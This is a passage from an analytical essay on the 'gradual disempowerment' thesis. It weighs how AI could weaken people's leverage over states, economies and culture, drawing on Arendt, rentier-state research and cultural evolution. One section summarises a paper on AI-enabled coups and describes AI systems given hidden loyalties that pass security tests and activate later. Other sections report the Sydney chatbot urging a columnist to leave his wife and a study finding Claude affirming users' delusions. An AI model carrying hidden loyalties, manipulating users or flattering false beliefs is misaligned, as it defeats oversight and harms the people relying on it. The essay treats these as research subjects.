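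Rulers' need for taxes gave people a less violent kind of influence. Tilly argued that European rulers who wanted to make war had to extract the means from their own populations, and built national states in the process without intending to. People resisted, and rulers often found it easier to bargain than to fight over every payment. Margaret Levi argued that English kings had a weaker bargaining position than French kings and therefore conceded more.

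But rulers who needed people did not always bargain with them. *Millennium of European State Formation*, a review of Tilly's work, notes that in large farming regions where little money circulated, rulers could collect taxes only by coercion. Russia's rulers needed their peasants and tied them to the land, and slave owners needed their slaves. These cases are a problem for Duvenaud's claim that life can only get so bad when you're needed. People have influence only if they can withhold what a ruler needs and survive the consequences.

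Soldiers can do that more easily than peasants because they have the weapons. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways soldiers restrain a government. If it mistreats its forces, or the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt recounts that when the National Guard confronted unarmed students in Berkeley, one guardsman threw down his weapon and shouted that he couldn't stand it any more. His superiors sent him for a psychiatric examination.

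Officials have influence because nobody can write rules that settle every case. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky described teachers, police officers and welfare workers who have too many cases and too little time, so they have to decide which rules to enforce and against whom. He concluded that their habits effectively become the government's policy. A police officer who lets a driver off with a warning is making policy in this sense. Lipsky noted that officials could also use this discretion unkindly, keeping people waiting or judging them by stereotypes to get through the day's work.

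Officials can also stop a new ruler from governing. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. Senior civil servants refused to work for the new leaders, the central bank would not give them money, and a general strike brought the city to a standstill. The putsch collapsed within a week.

### How AI could replace them

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could reduce a state's dependence on people while making it more capable. Taxes are the simplest case. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in roughly four fifths of US federal revenue. If AI did most of the work, much of that money would have to come from the companies that own or use the AI, and a government would gain less revenue from keeping its citizens healthy, educated and employed.

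The government would still have to bargain with AI companies, which can threaten to build their next data centres in another country, much as merchants once threatened to move their money. The leverage that millions of taxpayers now share would pass to a few firms, which would want quite different things from the state than taxpayers do.

Kulveit and colleagues expect police and armies to gain much wider surveillance and more capable autonomous weapons. A government might predict a protest and prevent it before it grew large enough to matter. Governments would also find AI attractive, and everyone else should worry, because an AI system that its controllers manage to control doesn't take bribes, build up a faction or object to an order on grounds of conscience.

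AI could replace officials by judging cases that the rules don't settle, which Lipsky thought only people could do. It could also draft laws and decide court cases.

Computers replaced some officials long before capable AI. In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described two agencies, one handling student grants and the other traffic fines, where computers had taken over most routine decisions. The officials who used to judge each case had largely disappeared, and their discretion had passed to the people who designed the software and translated the law into it. Bovens and Zouridis called this a "system-level bureaucracy". It needed only a database and a set of rules, so they deserve more credit for this part of the argument than anyone writing about AI. Systems that can judge awkward cases extend this change to welfare offices and police stations, where fixed rules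 were never enough.

Citizens might well welcome the change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that crime and petty corruption could fall while public services improved. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, and even what existing laws meant. In Wiblin's interview, Duvenaud said that politicians may become little more than a channel for AI advice, and that voters may feel better represented as a result, at least at first. He expects voters to keep electing candidates who promise to protect human jobs but then find no workable way to do it. He pointed out that nuclear weapons were also built without a referendum.

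How much people would lose depends on why states treat them well now. Kulveit and colleagues partly explain public education as a response to a state's need for skilled workers. But they cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose 2022 article argues that rulers often built school systems after outbreaks of mass violence, to teach children to obey. If she is right, rulers acted more because they feared rebellion than because they needed skilled workers. A state that no longer needed workers might then still have a reason to look after people, as long as they could threaten it.

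### Arendt's robot soldiers

Arendt examined what makes that threat effective. She distinguished power from violence, which most political theorists treat as nearly the same. Power, in her sense, is a group's ability to act together, and it disappears when the group breaks up. Violence depends on weapons and other tools. A robber with a gun can make people obey him without having power in this sense.

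Governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, so Arendt thought that further improvements hardly mattered, but that the troops' willingness to use the weapons did. Once troops stop obeying, rebels may get the weapons, as they did within hours in the Hungarian revolution. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Slave owners, whose slaves outnumbered them, relied on one another's support.

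The one exception Arendt allowed was robot soldiers, which would remove people from the use of force altogether and might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased".

Arendt mentions this possibility only in passing, in one sentence before turning to slavery. She took the idea from the engineer M. W. Thring, who predicted that robots would make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years, but they had not done so half a century later. She quotes his prediction earlier in the book, and it also appears in *Reflections on Violence*, a version of the argument she published in February 1969.

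But Arendt developed the theory behind the aside thoroughly, and the exception follows from it. If weapons are useless to a ruler without people willing to fire them, a weapon that needs no one to fire it matters more than one that is only more destructive. On armed force, then, Arendt identified both the cause and the consequence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which makes her work a clear anticipation in Merton's terms. The Hannah Arendt Center's blog discussed the passage's relevance to new weapons in *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), and the center's director applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (2022), three years before *Gradual Disempowerment*.

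Arendt also partly anticipated the argument about officials. She called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" because no one in it can be held responsible for what it does, and she thought it the most tyrannical kind of government. Kulveit and colleagues have much the same fear about AI administration that people can't understand or question.

Arendt held that violence can destroy power but never create it. Her ruler with the push button could kill anyone who disobeyed, but he would still need people to grow food, pay taxes and staff the ministries, and terror is a poor way to get them to do it well. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could do this work too. A ruler could then lose everyone's cooperation and still have a rich, well-run country, whereas La Boétie and Arendt both thought he would have no means left to rule.

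### Fewer people behind each strike

No army has replaced all its soldiers, but some military work now takes far fewer people. The US military's Maven system, supplied by the software company Palantir, uses AI to help find and select targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied how an American army corps used it in exercises. About 20 people using Maven did work comparable to that of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

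Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. If the two cells in Probasco's comparison had each prepared 1,000 targets in a day without sleeping, the larger cell could have spent 48 hours of staff time on each target, and the smaller one 29 minutes.

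An American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab, and its causes are disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

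The number of people involved matters to the argument about the state, whoever was at fault. A human may well have approved every target, but someone with half an hour to check a target is less likely to discover that a building is a school, and a group of 20 has fewer people who might refuse or tell a journalist than a larger group would. If the reports of ignored warnings are true, some people did notice a problem and could not stop the strike.

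Maven is still far from Arendt's exception, because the attacks required pilots, sailors and mechanics, who could have refused to take part. The targets were also in another country, and soldiers have often been more reluctant to fire on their own people, so the Iran war can't show whether AI would make it easier for a government to attack its own people.

### What oil states show

Researchers have better evidence on taxes, because states funded by oil revenue already manage largely without them. The economist Hossein Mahdavy called these "rentier states" in 1970, using Iran as his main example, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in the 1980s. If people get a say because rulers need their taxes, oil should make countries less democratic.

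In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil does hinder democracy. He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies scored lower on a 0-to-10 democracy scale five years later, after he allowed for income, religion and their earlier scores. He estimated that a country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points.

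Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy people off, they can spend more on security forces, and their citizens are less likely to move into the industrial and office jobs in which people learn to organise. The third is particularly relevant to AI, which could eliminate such jobs where they already exist.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the claim that relying on oil and minerals makes countries less democratic. A country may have been undemocratic for centuries before anyone found oil there, and a badly governed country may depend on oil because it never developed other industries. Comparing either with Denmark would make oil look more harmful than it is. So Haber and Menaldo tracked 168 countries over time, using records that began as early as 1800 and ended in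 2006. They tested whether a country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals, and compared it with resource-poor countries in the same region. They found no harmful effect over the long run, and in many versions of the test, more resource income went with more democracy.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hid a turning point. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry and its profits. After reanalysing the data with this in mind, they found that since about 1980 oil had made it harder for countries to become democracies.

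If Haber and Menaldo are right, not needing citizens' taxes doesn't make governments much less democratic, so the danger from AI has to come mainly from replacing soldiers and officials. If Ross is right, the loss of taxes is dangerous by itself, although 1.5 points out of 10 is far from the end of democracy. If the reply is right, it matters who receives the income from AI, because a country with no large AI companies might lose income tax revenue and gain very little to replace it.

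None of these studies covers a state that needs nobody, because oil states still need people to produce the oil and guard the government. Iran, the standard example of a rentier state, fell partly because both groups stopped working for it. In autumn 1978 oil workers went on strike, and output fell from about six million barrels a day to about one and a half million. The following February the army declared itself neutral, and the Shah's last government collapsed the same day. Some Gulf monarchies have reduced this risk by hiring foreigners, whom they can deport, for most of the work. A state can therefore need a great deal of labour without its own citizens gaining any leverage from it.

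### The Intelligence Curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies research on oil states to AI. Its title comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. One of its essays grew out of the forum post *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*.

Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten whoever is in power, through elections or revolt. If AI earns the money instead, schools and decent wages no longer bring a financial return. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, but that won't help if nobody has a reason to fund the school. Drago and Laine would start to worry if the share of government revenue from AI and the companies that depend on it approached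 the share that oil provides in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022.

*The Intelligence Curse* takes its most useful comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman built public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

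Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting an insurgency in Dhofar province when he came to power. Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so taxes can't explain why one was so much more generous than the other. Fear of revolt can explain the difference, and it benefited people even though the government had little use for their work.

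Drago and Laine don't expect rulers' fear of rebellion to protect people from AI. A ruler who makes concessions can withdraw them later, and they think AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would let a government find and defeat almost any rebellion. They place more hope in countries that are already well governed, citing research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 for each citizen.

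The Norwegian example is encouraging for rich democracies, which, like Norway, would have their institutions in place before the new income arrived. But about 70% of Norway's government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the country still needs its workers, police and soldiers. People might also behave differently if they lived entirely on payments from the state. Duvenaud compares them to baby birds in a nest, where any food one gets is food the others don't. People in that position would have a reason to want their neighbours to have less influence.

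The comparison between AI and oil is weakest on profits. Oil makes governments rich because few places have it, whereas several companies sell similar AI systems and could compete until little profit is left to tax. Drago and Laine expect the owners of land, energy and computing power to do well also, so a government could tax them. But its revenue would then depend on many kinds of owners, which would give it less independence than a single oilfield would.

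The charge of rediscovering social theory without credit doesn't apply to *The Intelligence Curse*, because Drago and Laine name rentier-state theory as their model and quote the people who study it. They add a more extreme version of a known cause. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them, but AI does not run out and keeps improving. AI could also replace the people every oil state still needs. This second difference is by far the more important, because it would remove the means by which Iranians brought down the Shah.

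### Coups that need few people

*The Intelligence Curse* is about slow-acting incentives, while *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what one person or a small group could do quickly. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed help from many others, most of whom could refuse or reveal the plot.

Suppose everyone who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. La Boétie's six favourites would keep the secret 94% of the time, but his six hundred would keep it only about 0.24% of the time. A leader who could replace the six hundred with AI would therefore be much more likely to succeed, even if the AI fought no better than they did.

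Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems they sell to the army, and those systems could pass every security test and act much later. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to develop weapons, plan strategy or break into computers until nobody could resist them.

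An AI-enabled coup differs from gradual disempowerment because somebody intends it and the winners are human, but it depends on the same structural change. Governments would give AI the jobs of soldiers and officials for ordinary reasons, to save money or keep up with a rival. This would remove the people who might have refused to take part in a coup, and the plotters would only have to take advantage of their absence.

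Arendt's exception already covers a general or president who replaces soldiers with obedient machines. The idea of secret loyalties owes much less to earlier writers. Plotters have long tried to place their own supporters in an army, but they had to recruit them one at a time, and each recruit could change his mind. A developer could put the same hidden loyalty into every copy of a system, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that the system might pass it on to the next generation of AI it helps build. They also predict that coups could succeed in long-established democracies, which does not follow from the history of coups.

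It is much less certain that anyone could make an AI system's loyalty both reliable and undetectable. Developers can't yet guarantee that a model will follow even their open instructions in every situation, and a hidden instruction would have to work years later in circumstances they had never tested. A ruler who no longer had to fear his archers would also have to trust whoever had trained the systems that replaced them.

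## Whether culture can spread without people

Kulveit and colleagues think culture, like the economy and the state, has served people tolerably well because it could not continue without people. They count beliefs as culture, along with habits, values, art and the media. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd, for example, usually does so because of something he believes, and he learned most of his beliefs from other people.

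### Ideas that need hosts

Their argument draws on the study of cultural evolution, which the biologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd helped to found. In *Culture Is Essential*, the opening chapter of their 2005 book *Not by Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd define culture as information that people acquire from one another by teaching or imitation and that can affect their behavior. People have different ideas and copy some more often than others. They tend to imitate the successful and can't easily imitate the dead, so beliefs that help people prosper usually spread and beliefs that kill them usually disappear. Groups also compete, so if groups with loyal members survive more often, loyalty becomes more common.

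This safeguard is weak because harmful ideas can last a long time. Richerson and Boyd's main example is the readiness of men in the American South to answer insults with violence. They trace it to herders who settled where there was little law and needed a fearsome reputation to deter thieves. If that reputation no longer helps, they expect the custom to disappear eventually because men who keep it up die at a higher rate, but this could take generations.

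Kulveit and colleagues call the people who carry an idea its hosts, by analogy with parasites. An idea could spread at its hosts' expense, but one that ruined whole communities tended to vanish with them, which limited the damage. They acknowledge that the limit wasn't strict, since ideologies have driven people to suicide and genocide.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that much of this protection is left. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of separate peasant cultures, and neighbours soon replaced any that went badly wrong. Most have since merged into a few hundred national cultures, and then into one culture that the world's elites share. Peace and wealth now let bad customs survive, so culture drifts. The main check left is that some groups have more children than others. The Amish, an insular Christian group, double about every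 twenty years, and at that rate 400,000 people would become about 400 million in two centuries.

If Hanson is right, the host limit had already become very slow before anyone built capable AI, so AI would remove less protection than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. But a check that takes centuries still works as long as every idea needs living people. Hanson also says that AI systems could bring back strong selection if they were free to develop their own cultures. That might resolve his worry about customs that stop a culture from surviving, but a culture could thrive among machines and be terrible for people.

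### How AI could remove the limit

Earlier inventions changed how ideas travelled without replacing the people who had them. A printing press copies a book, but somebody has to write it and other people have to want it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could take over every part people play in culture, by producing ideas, choosing among them and passing them on, including to other AI systems. Some ideas would then spread because they are easy for AI systems to process and repeat, and an ideology hostile to people could spread without many human followers.

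AI systems could sustain a creed that would otherwise die out. Suppose a creed has 1,000 followers and kills 30% of them each year, while every five followers convert one new person a year. It loses 300 people and gains 200 in the first year, and it keeps shrinking by a tenth each year until about 120 followers are left after 20 years. Now suppose AI systems convert another 200 people a year, however few followers remain. The creed then grows toward 2,000 followers, the level at which 600 die and 600 join each year, even though it still kills 30% of its followers annually.

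People might also lose influence over culture without any such harm. Kulveit and colleagues compare this outcome to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures remain marginal even though many of their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever. In the worse outcome, AI systems produce a culture that people can't follow, or use them as a resource in ideological battles they barely understand.

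*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that the old limit would disappear, but objects that people with money would still decide what to watch and read, and few of them would pay for an ideology that called for their deaths. It also argues that people who fell for harmful content would visibly do worse, and that others would copy those who were flourishing.

This is Richerson and Boyd's own mechanism, and it could work well if people kept their money and could tell who was flourishing. It gives less reassurance about the messages that AI systems send each other at work, which nobody buys and few people would read. The post replies that people would prefer to deal with AI systems whose culture was good for them, but people would first have to notice which systems those were.

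### The "Sydney" persona

Kulveit and colleagues' best example of an idea that machines can carry is a chatbot persona. In early 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and users found that it sometimes called itself Sydney. As Sydney, it gave volatile, defensive and sometimes hostile replies. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

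People posted their conversations with Sydney online, and journalists wrote about them. Developers then trained later models on text that included these posts and articles. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting are enough to produce Sydney-like behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, Meta. They add that AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent this behaviour.

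A machine produced a pattern of behaviour, and later machines could reproduce it although nobody had deliberately taught them to. The pattern could presumably survive in those models even if everyone forgot about Sydney. But people did nearly all the selecting. They shared the conversations because they found them strange and funny, and developers then suppressed the persona because it was bad for business.

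The models may also resemble each other because developers train them on decades of fiction about resentful computers. A model might therefore behave like Sydney without any text about Sydney in its training data. Comparing models trained with and without the 2023 posts would help settle this, but Kulveit and colleagues cite no such test. They also say the actual harm was small.

### What AI has changed so far

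*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which Kulveit and colleagues cite, had already argued that AI was changing how cultural ideas arise, how they spread and which ones last. Its best-documented case is the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, and in one of them it made a move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. Researchers later used a similar program to rate professional play and found that its quality had barely improved between 1950 and the match but rose sharply afterwards. Players copied AlphaGo's moves and also began to invent moves unlike AlphaGo's or earlier players'.

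Machine discoveries entered human culture in this case because players could learn them and see that they won games. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) lists both among the conditions for a machine's discovery to last. In its laboratory experiment, people understood strategies discovered by machines and passed them on when the conditions held. This is encouraging for useful discoveries, but the conditions matter only as long as the learners are people.

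Brinkmann and colleagues expect culture to become a hybrid that people and machines make together. They also describe one reason machines may still depend on people. Models trained repeatedly on other models' output tend to lose variety, which researchers call model collapse. If only fresh human writing could prevent this, culture would have a human bottleneck, which people could in principle use as leverage. But Brinkmann and colleagues think machines could probably find ways to preserve variety by themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), a more recent survey, predicts that AI will introduce new kinds of cultural change and speed up existing ones.

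OpenAI's agents came closer to a culture without human hosts when they worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, because machines did the inventing, much of the selecting and nearly all of the passing on. But this lasted less than four days, and people set the goal.

Most of AI's measurable influence on culture still passes through people. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Dmitry Kobak, Rita González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) looked for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared. It estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Hiromu Yakura, Ezequiel Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that speakers in academic talks on YouTube had also begun to use words that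 ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve".

Linguists have long described language change as the unintended result of many people each trying to communicate. *Technohybridism* (2026) adds machine-generated text as a new input to that process and proposes conditions for distinguishing its effects from ordinary change. The spread of a few fashionable words is harmless, but influence on opinions matters more. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with chatbots. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

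### A million and a half conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm inside individual conversations. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who helped to write the gradual disempowerment paper, are the other two authors. The four researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for each of three dangers:

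- The conversation could give the user a false picture of reality.
- The user could hand moral judgements over to the AI.
- The user could let the AI take decisions or actions that ought to express the user's own values.

The most common severe danger was a false picture of reality, which the model found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such conversations a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle received at least one moderate or severe rating, compared with about 5% of those about society and culture and fewer than 1% of those about software.

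These figures measure potential harm. Signs that a user had actually come to hold or act on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions at odds with the user's values in 0.018%. In some cases Claude had agreed that a user was a prophet or the target of a conspiracy. Other users sent messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it. The true rates may well be higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always report it in the chat.

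The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is an easy standard on a four-level scale. A rater who called every conversation "mild" would meet that standard on all but the severe ones.

Sharma and colleagues' results provide little evidence about culture as a whole. They show that AI can strengthen one person's belief, even when the belief harms them. But the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so the study can't show whether the belief then reached anyone else, or whether people in general were losing influence over which ideas spread.

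In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. This finding is the most relevant to culture because developers often use such ratings in training, so people may be selecting for AI behaviour that is bad for them. That is a problem for the view that consumers would keep culture serving their interests. The share of conversations with this potential for harm also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

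### The culture industry

Complaints about passive audiences are much older than chatbots. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), the German philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno described film, radio and magazines as a single "culture industry". They argued that companies worked from a few formulas, sorted the public into categories and made something for each, so people felt they were choosing when the companies had already planned their choices.

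Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could make people passive consumers of a culture designed to exploit their weaknesses. Horkheimer and Adorno thought this had already happened, and their account fits recommendation algorithms very well. They have a strong claim to have made the milder version of the argument first, in which people have little control over the plentiful entertainment they watch.

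But the culture industry that Horkheimer and Adorno described depended on people at every stage, including as an audience. People wrote the scripts and bought the tickets, and both men thought entertainment helped tired workers face another day at work.

### Blackmore's temes

The psychologist Susan Blackmore described a way culture could spread without people. She built on the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of the meme, which is anything people copy from one another, such as a tune or a recipe. In her book chapter *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose* (2010), submitted in 2007, she proposed the word "temes" for information that machines copy, vary and select without human help.

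Blackmore's argument contains each step of the argument Kulveit and colleagues made in 2025. She wrote that some copied behaviours may be so burdensome or dangerous that they kill off the species that copies them and so die out too, which is the host limit. She then described machines taking over the hosts' work. Printing presses did the copying, but people still wrote the books and chose which to read. Search engines had begun to do some of the choosing, and software could already produce new essays and poems by recombining old ones.

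She concluded that once machines could also repair themselves and run their own power stations, temes could carry on even if every human died. In *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines* (2009), she added that people were "happily allowing" software to take over the selecting because they had more information than they could handle, and that they still thought they were in control.

An early objection, *Memes and the Singularity* (*Skepticblog*, 2009), argued that the cycle was incomplete without people, who give information its context and use. It asked whether temes would need artificial intelligence before they could evolve independently. Blackmore came close to agreeing in the comments on her essay *Temes* (2010), where she told a reader who had praised internet search that he was still the one choosing the information. She wrote that the crucial step would come when artificial systems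 searched "for their own purposes".

Blackmore therefore described the whole mechanism about fifteen years before Kulveit and colleagues. They differ on when people lose their influence. Blackmore concentrated on the point at which machines could reproduce and power themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence much earlier, once AI has replaced human thinking, even if people still build the servers and run the power stations. Blackmore noticed that people's role would shrink in the meantime, but she did not work out what they would lose.

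Kulveit and colleagues also give more ordinary reasons why people might let this happen. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people can't easily find elsewhere, and anyone who avoids AI may find it harder to take part in a culture that depends on it. Blackmore relied more on the general tendency of things that can copy themselves to spread.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is also easier to accept than the theory of memes, because it requires only that ideas vary and that some spread more than others. Many scientists who study culture reject memes. Richerson and Boyd, for example, think ideas need not come in separate units that people copy faithfully.

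Little of this is new by the three tests for novelty. The cause is the one Blackmore gave, and the main new prediction is that people could lose control of culture while machines still depend on them for electricity. Kulveit and colleagues are more hopeful that people can guide culture, for instance through education, whereas Blackmore told a reader that nobody can control such a vast process from the inside. But they disagree about how much control people ever had, which doesn't make the danger new.

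The argument about culture is therefore less likely to be new than the one about the state, and probably less likely than the one about labour. Arendt wrote one sentence about robot soldiers and Ricardo wrote two about fully automated labour, but Blackmore devoted a chapter, a lecture and several essays to temes. If Kulveit and colleagues reached the idea independently, it is a rediscovery in Merton's sense. They cite Boyd, Richerson and Brinkmann but not Blackmore, so the complaint that safety researchers fail to credit earlier work is fair here too. The critics who make that complaint usually name Marx or Ellul, however.

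## Whether any institution would be left outside to correct the others

Losing influence over one part of society matters less if people can use another part to win it back, as they often have. Early British factory owners worked children for twelve hours a day or more, and competition gave them little reason to stop. Parliament, where landowners still outnumbered manufacturers, limited children's hours in 1833 and appointed inspectors to enforce the limits. Unions later restrained firms too, and voters and newspapers restrained governments.

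Researchers who think AI is different argue that it could enter the economy, the state and culture together, leaving none of them outside to correct the others. Suppose a disruption creates a one-in-five chance that people lose control of each, and that they can use any one they still control to correct the others. The chance of losing control of all three is 0.8% if the losses are independent, but 20%, or 25 times as high, if a single cause decides all three.

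The real risk presumably lies between these two cases, as it did for earlier technologies. Within a few decades, railways changed how people traded, fought wars and got their news, so AI would not be the first technology to enter several institutions at once. The argument therefore depends on the stronger claim that AI would weaken people's position in all of them.

### How trouble spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on each other is "agnostic to human values". A government can restrain a company, but the company can also use its money to change the law. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape government policy and public attitudes. Cultural movements have justified legal discrimination, and governments have used their control of information to excuse seizing people's property. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to be better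 than people at finding ways to use power in one institution to influence another.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, raised a good objection in the comments on his forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If the economy, the state and culture all serve people fairly well today, he asked, why wouldn't they reinforce each other and stay that way? If their influence on each other is neutral, it spreads good effects as easily as bad ones. It is also circular to argue that the economy will fail people because the state won't help them, and that the state won't help them because they have lost their economic power.

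Kulveit and colleagues argue that incentives push all three in the same direction. Firms, governments and individuals each gain by using AI in place of people, whatever the others do. One of Kulveit's co-authors told Davidson that close ties between culture and the economy would not stop both from going wrong. He was most worried that people would come to believe they should hand power to AI as quickly as possible. So the argument depends mainly on these shared incentives, while the links between institutions explain how far the damage could spread.

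### A state that pays its citizens out of AI profits

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that using one institution to fix problems in another can shift the burden onto the first. Their main example is a government that taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their wages. The invented figures below show how this could work in a country whose citizens own no shares.

| | Before AI | After AI |
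|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 12 |
| Company profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages | 20 | 4 |
| Tax on profits | 4 | 60 |
| Payments to citizens | 0 | 40 |
| Left for everything else the state does | 24 | 24 |
| What citizens have to spend | 40 | 48 |

Citizens end up a fifth better off, so they might happily vote for the arrangement. But before AI they supplied five sixths of the government's revenue, and now they depend on the government for five sixths of their income. If they all stopped work in protest, the government would lose only a sixteenth of its revenue, while most of them would soon be desperate if it stopped the payments.

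Living on state payments doesn't always make people powerless. Pensioners in many rich countries depend heavily on them, and politicians are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. But pensioners also have working children who would object, and governments still need those children's work. Nobody knows how well the vote would protect people if hardly anyone worked.

To avoid the yearly dependence, Davidson suggests that the government tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. In the example, once citizens owned a quarter of the companies, the government could stop the payments and cut its tax on profits from a third to a ninth, and citizens would still have 48 to spend.

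Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, replied that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, so the state would matter even more than before. Davidson pointed out that people already rely on the state for this. Another participant, answering for Kulveit, said that someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. That seems a fair answer. Davidson's plan would protect people from a government that stopped paying them, but much less from one that took their shares.

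Similar problems arise outside the economy. A government could regulate manipulative AI content to protect people, but this would give it more power over what they read. Voters could take more direct control of the government, but then anything that manipulated them would have more effect on the law.

Kulveit has complained that experts often overlook these connections. When he tells people that automation could take away their economic power, they say the state will redistribute the money. When he says the state may lose its reasons to do so, they say democratic values will prevent that. If he raises doubts about culture, they return to the economy or the government. He calls this a "shell game" and finds it especially common among people who specialise in one of the three fields. He also describes a "flinch", in which people follow the argument for a while and then change the subject to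 something more familiar, such as whether machines could give better massages.

Kulveit presents this as a personal account of his conversations, and it is not evidence that his critics are wrong. One reader told him that most people had only heard a short summary and found it unlikely. His complaint still matters, because an economist who relies on redistribution has to explain why a government would keep redistributing to people it no longer needed.

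### Weber and Marcuse on having nowhere to turn

In *Parliament and Government in Germany*, Max Weber asked what would happen if a government abolished private capitalism and ran every business itself (Weber, 1918). Workers in Prussia's state-owned mines and railways lived much like workers in large private firms, he wrote, but they were less free. Workers in a private firm could hope for help from the state, whereas for the state's own workers, "no help can be summoned from any authority" with an interest in opposing their employer.

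Weber thought that private and public bureaucracies restrained each other as long as they stayed separate. If they merged, the state bureaucracy would rule alone, as in ancient Egypt, but far more efficiently. People would find it even harder to escape, because they would depend on officials for their most basic needs. Weber could find no case of a bureaucracy disappearing after it had gained sole control, unless the whole culture around it collapsed.

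He also saw why supervision might fail. A monarch without a strong parliament has to check his officials through reports from other officials, and "everything goes round in circles". Kulveit and colleagues have the same worry about governments that need AI to review AI decisions.

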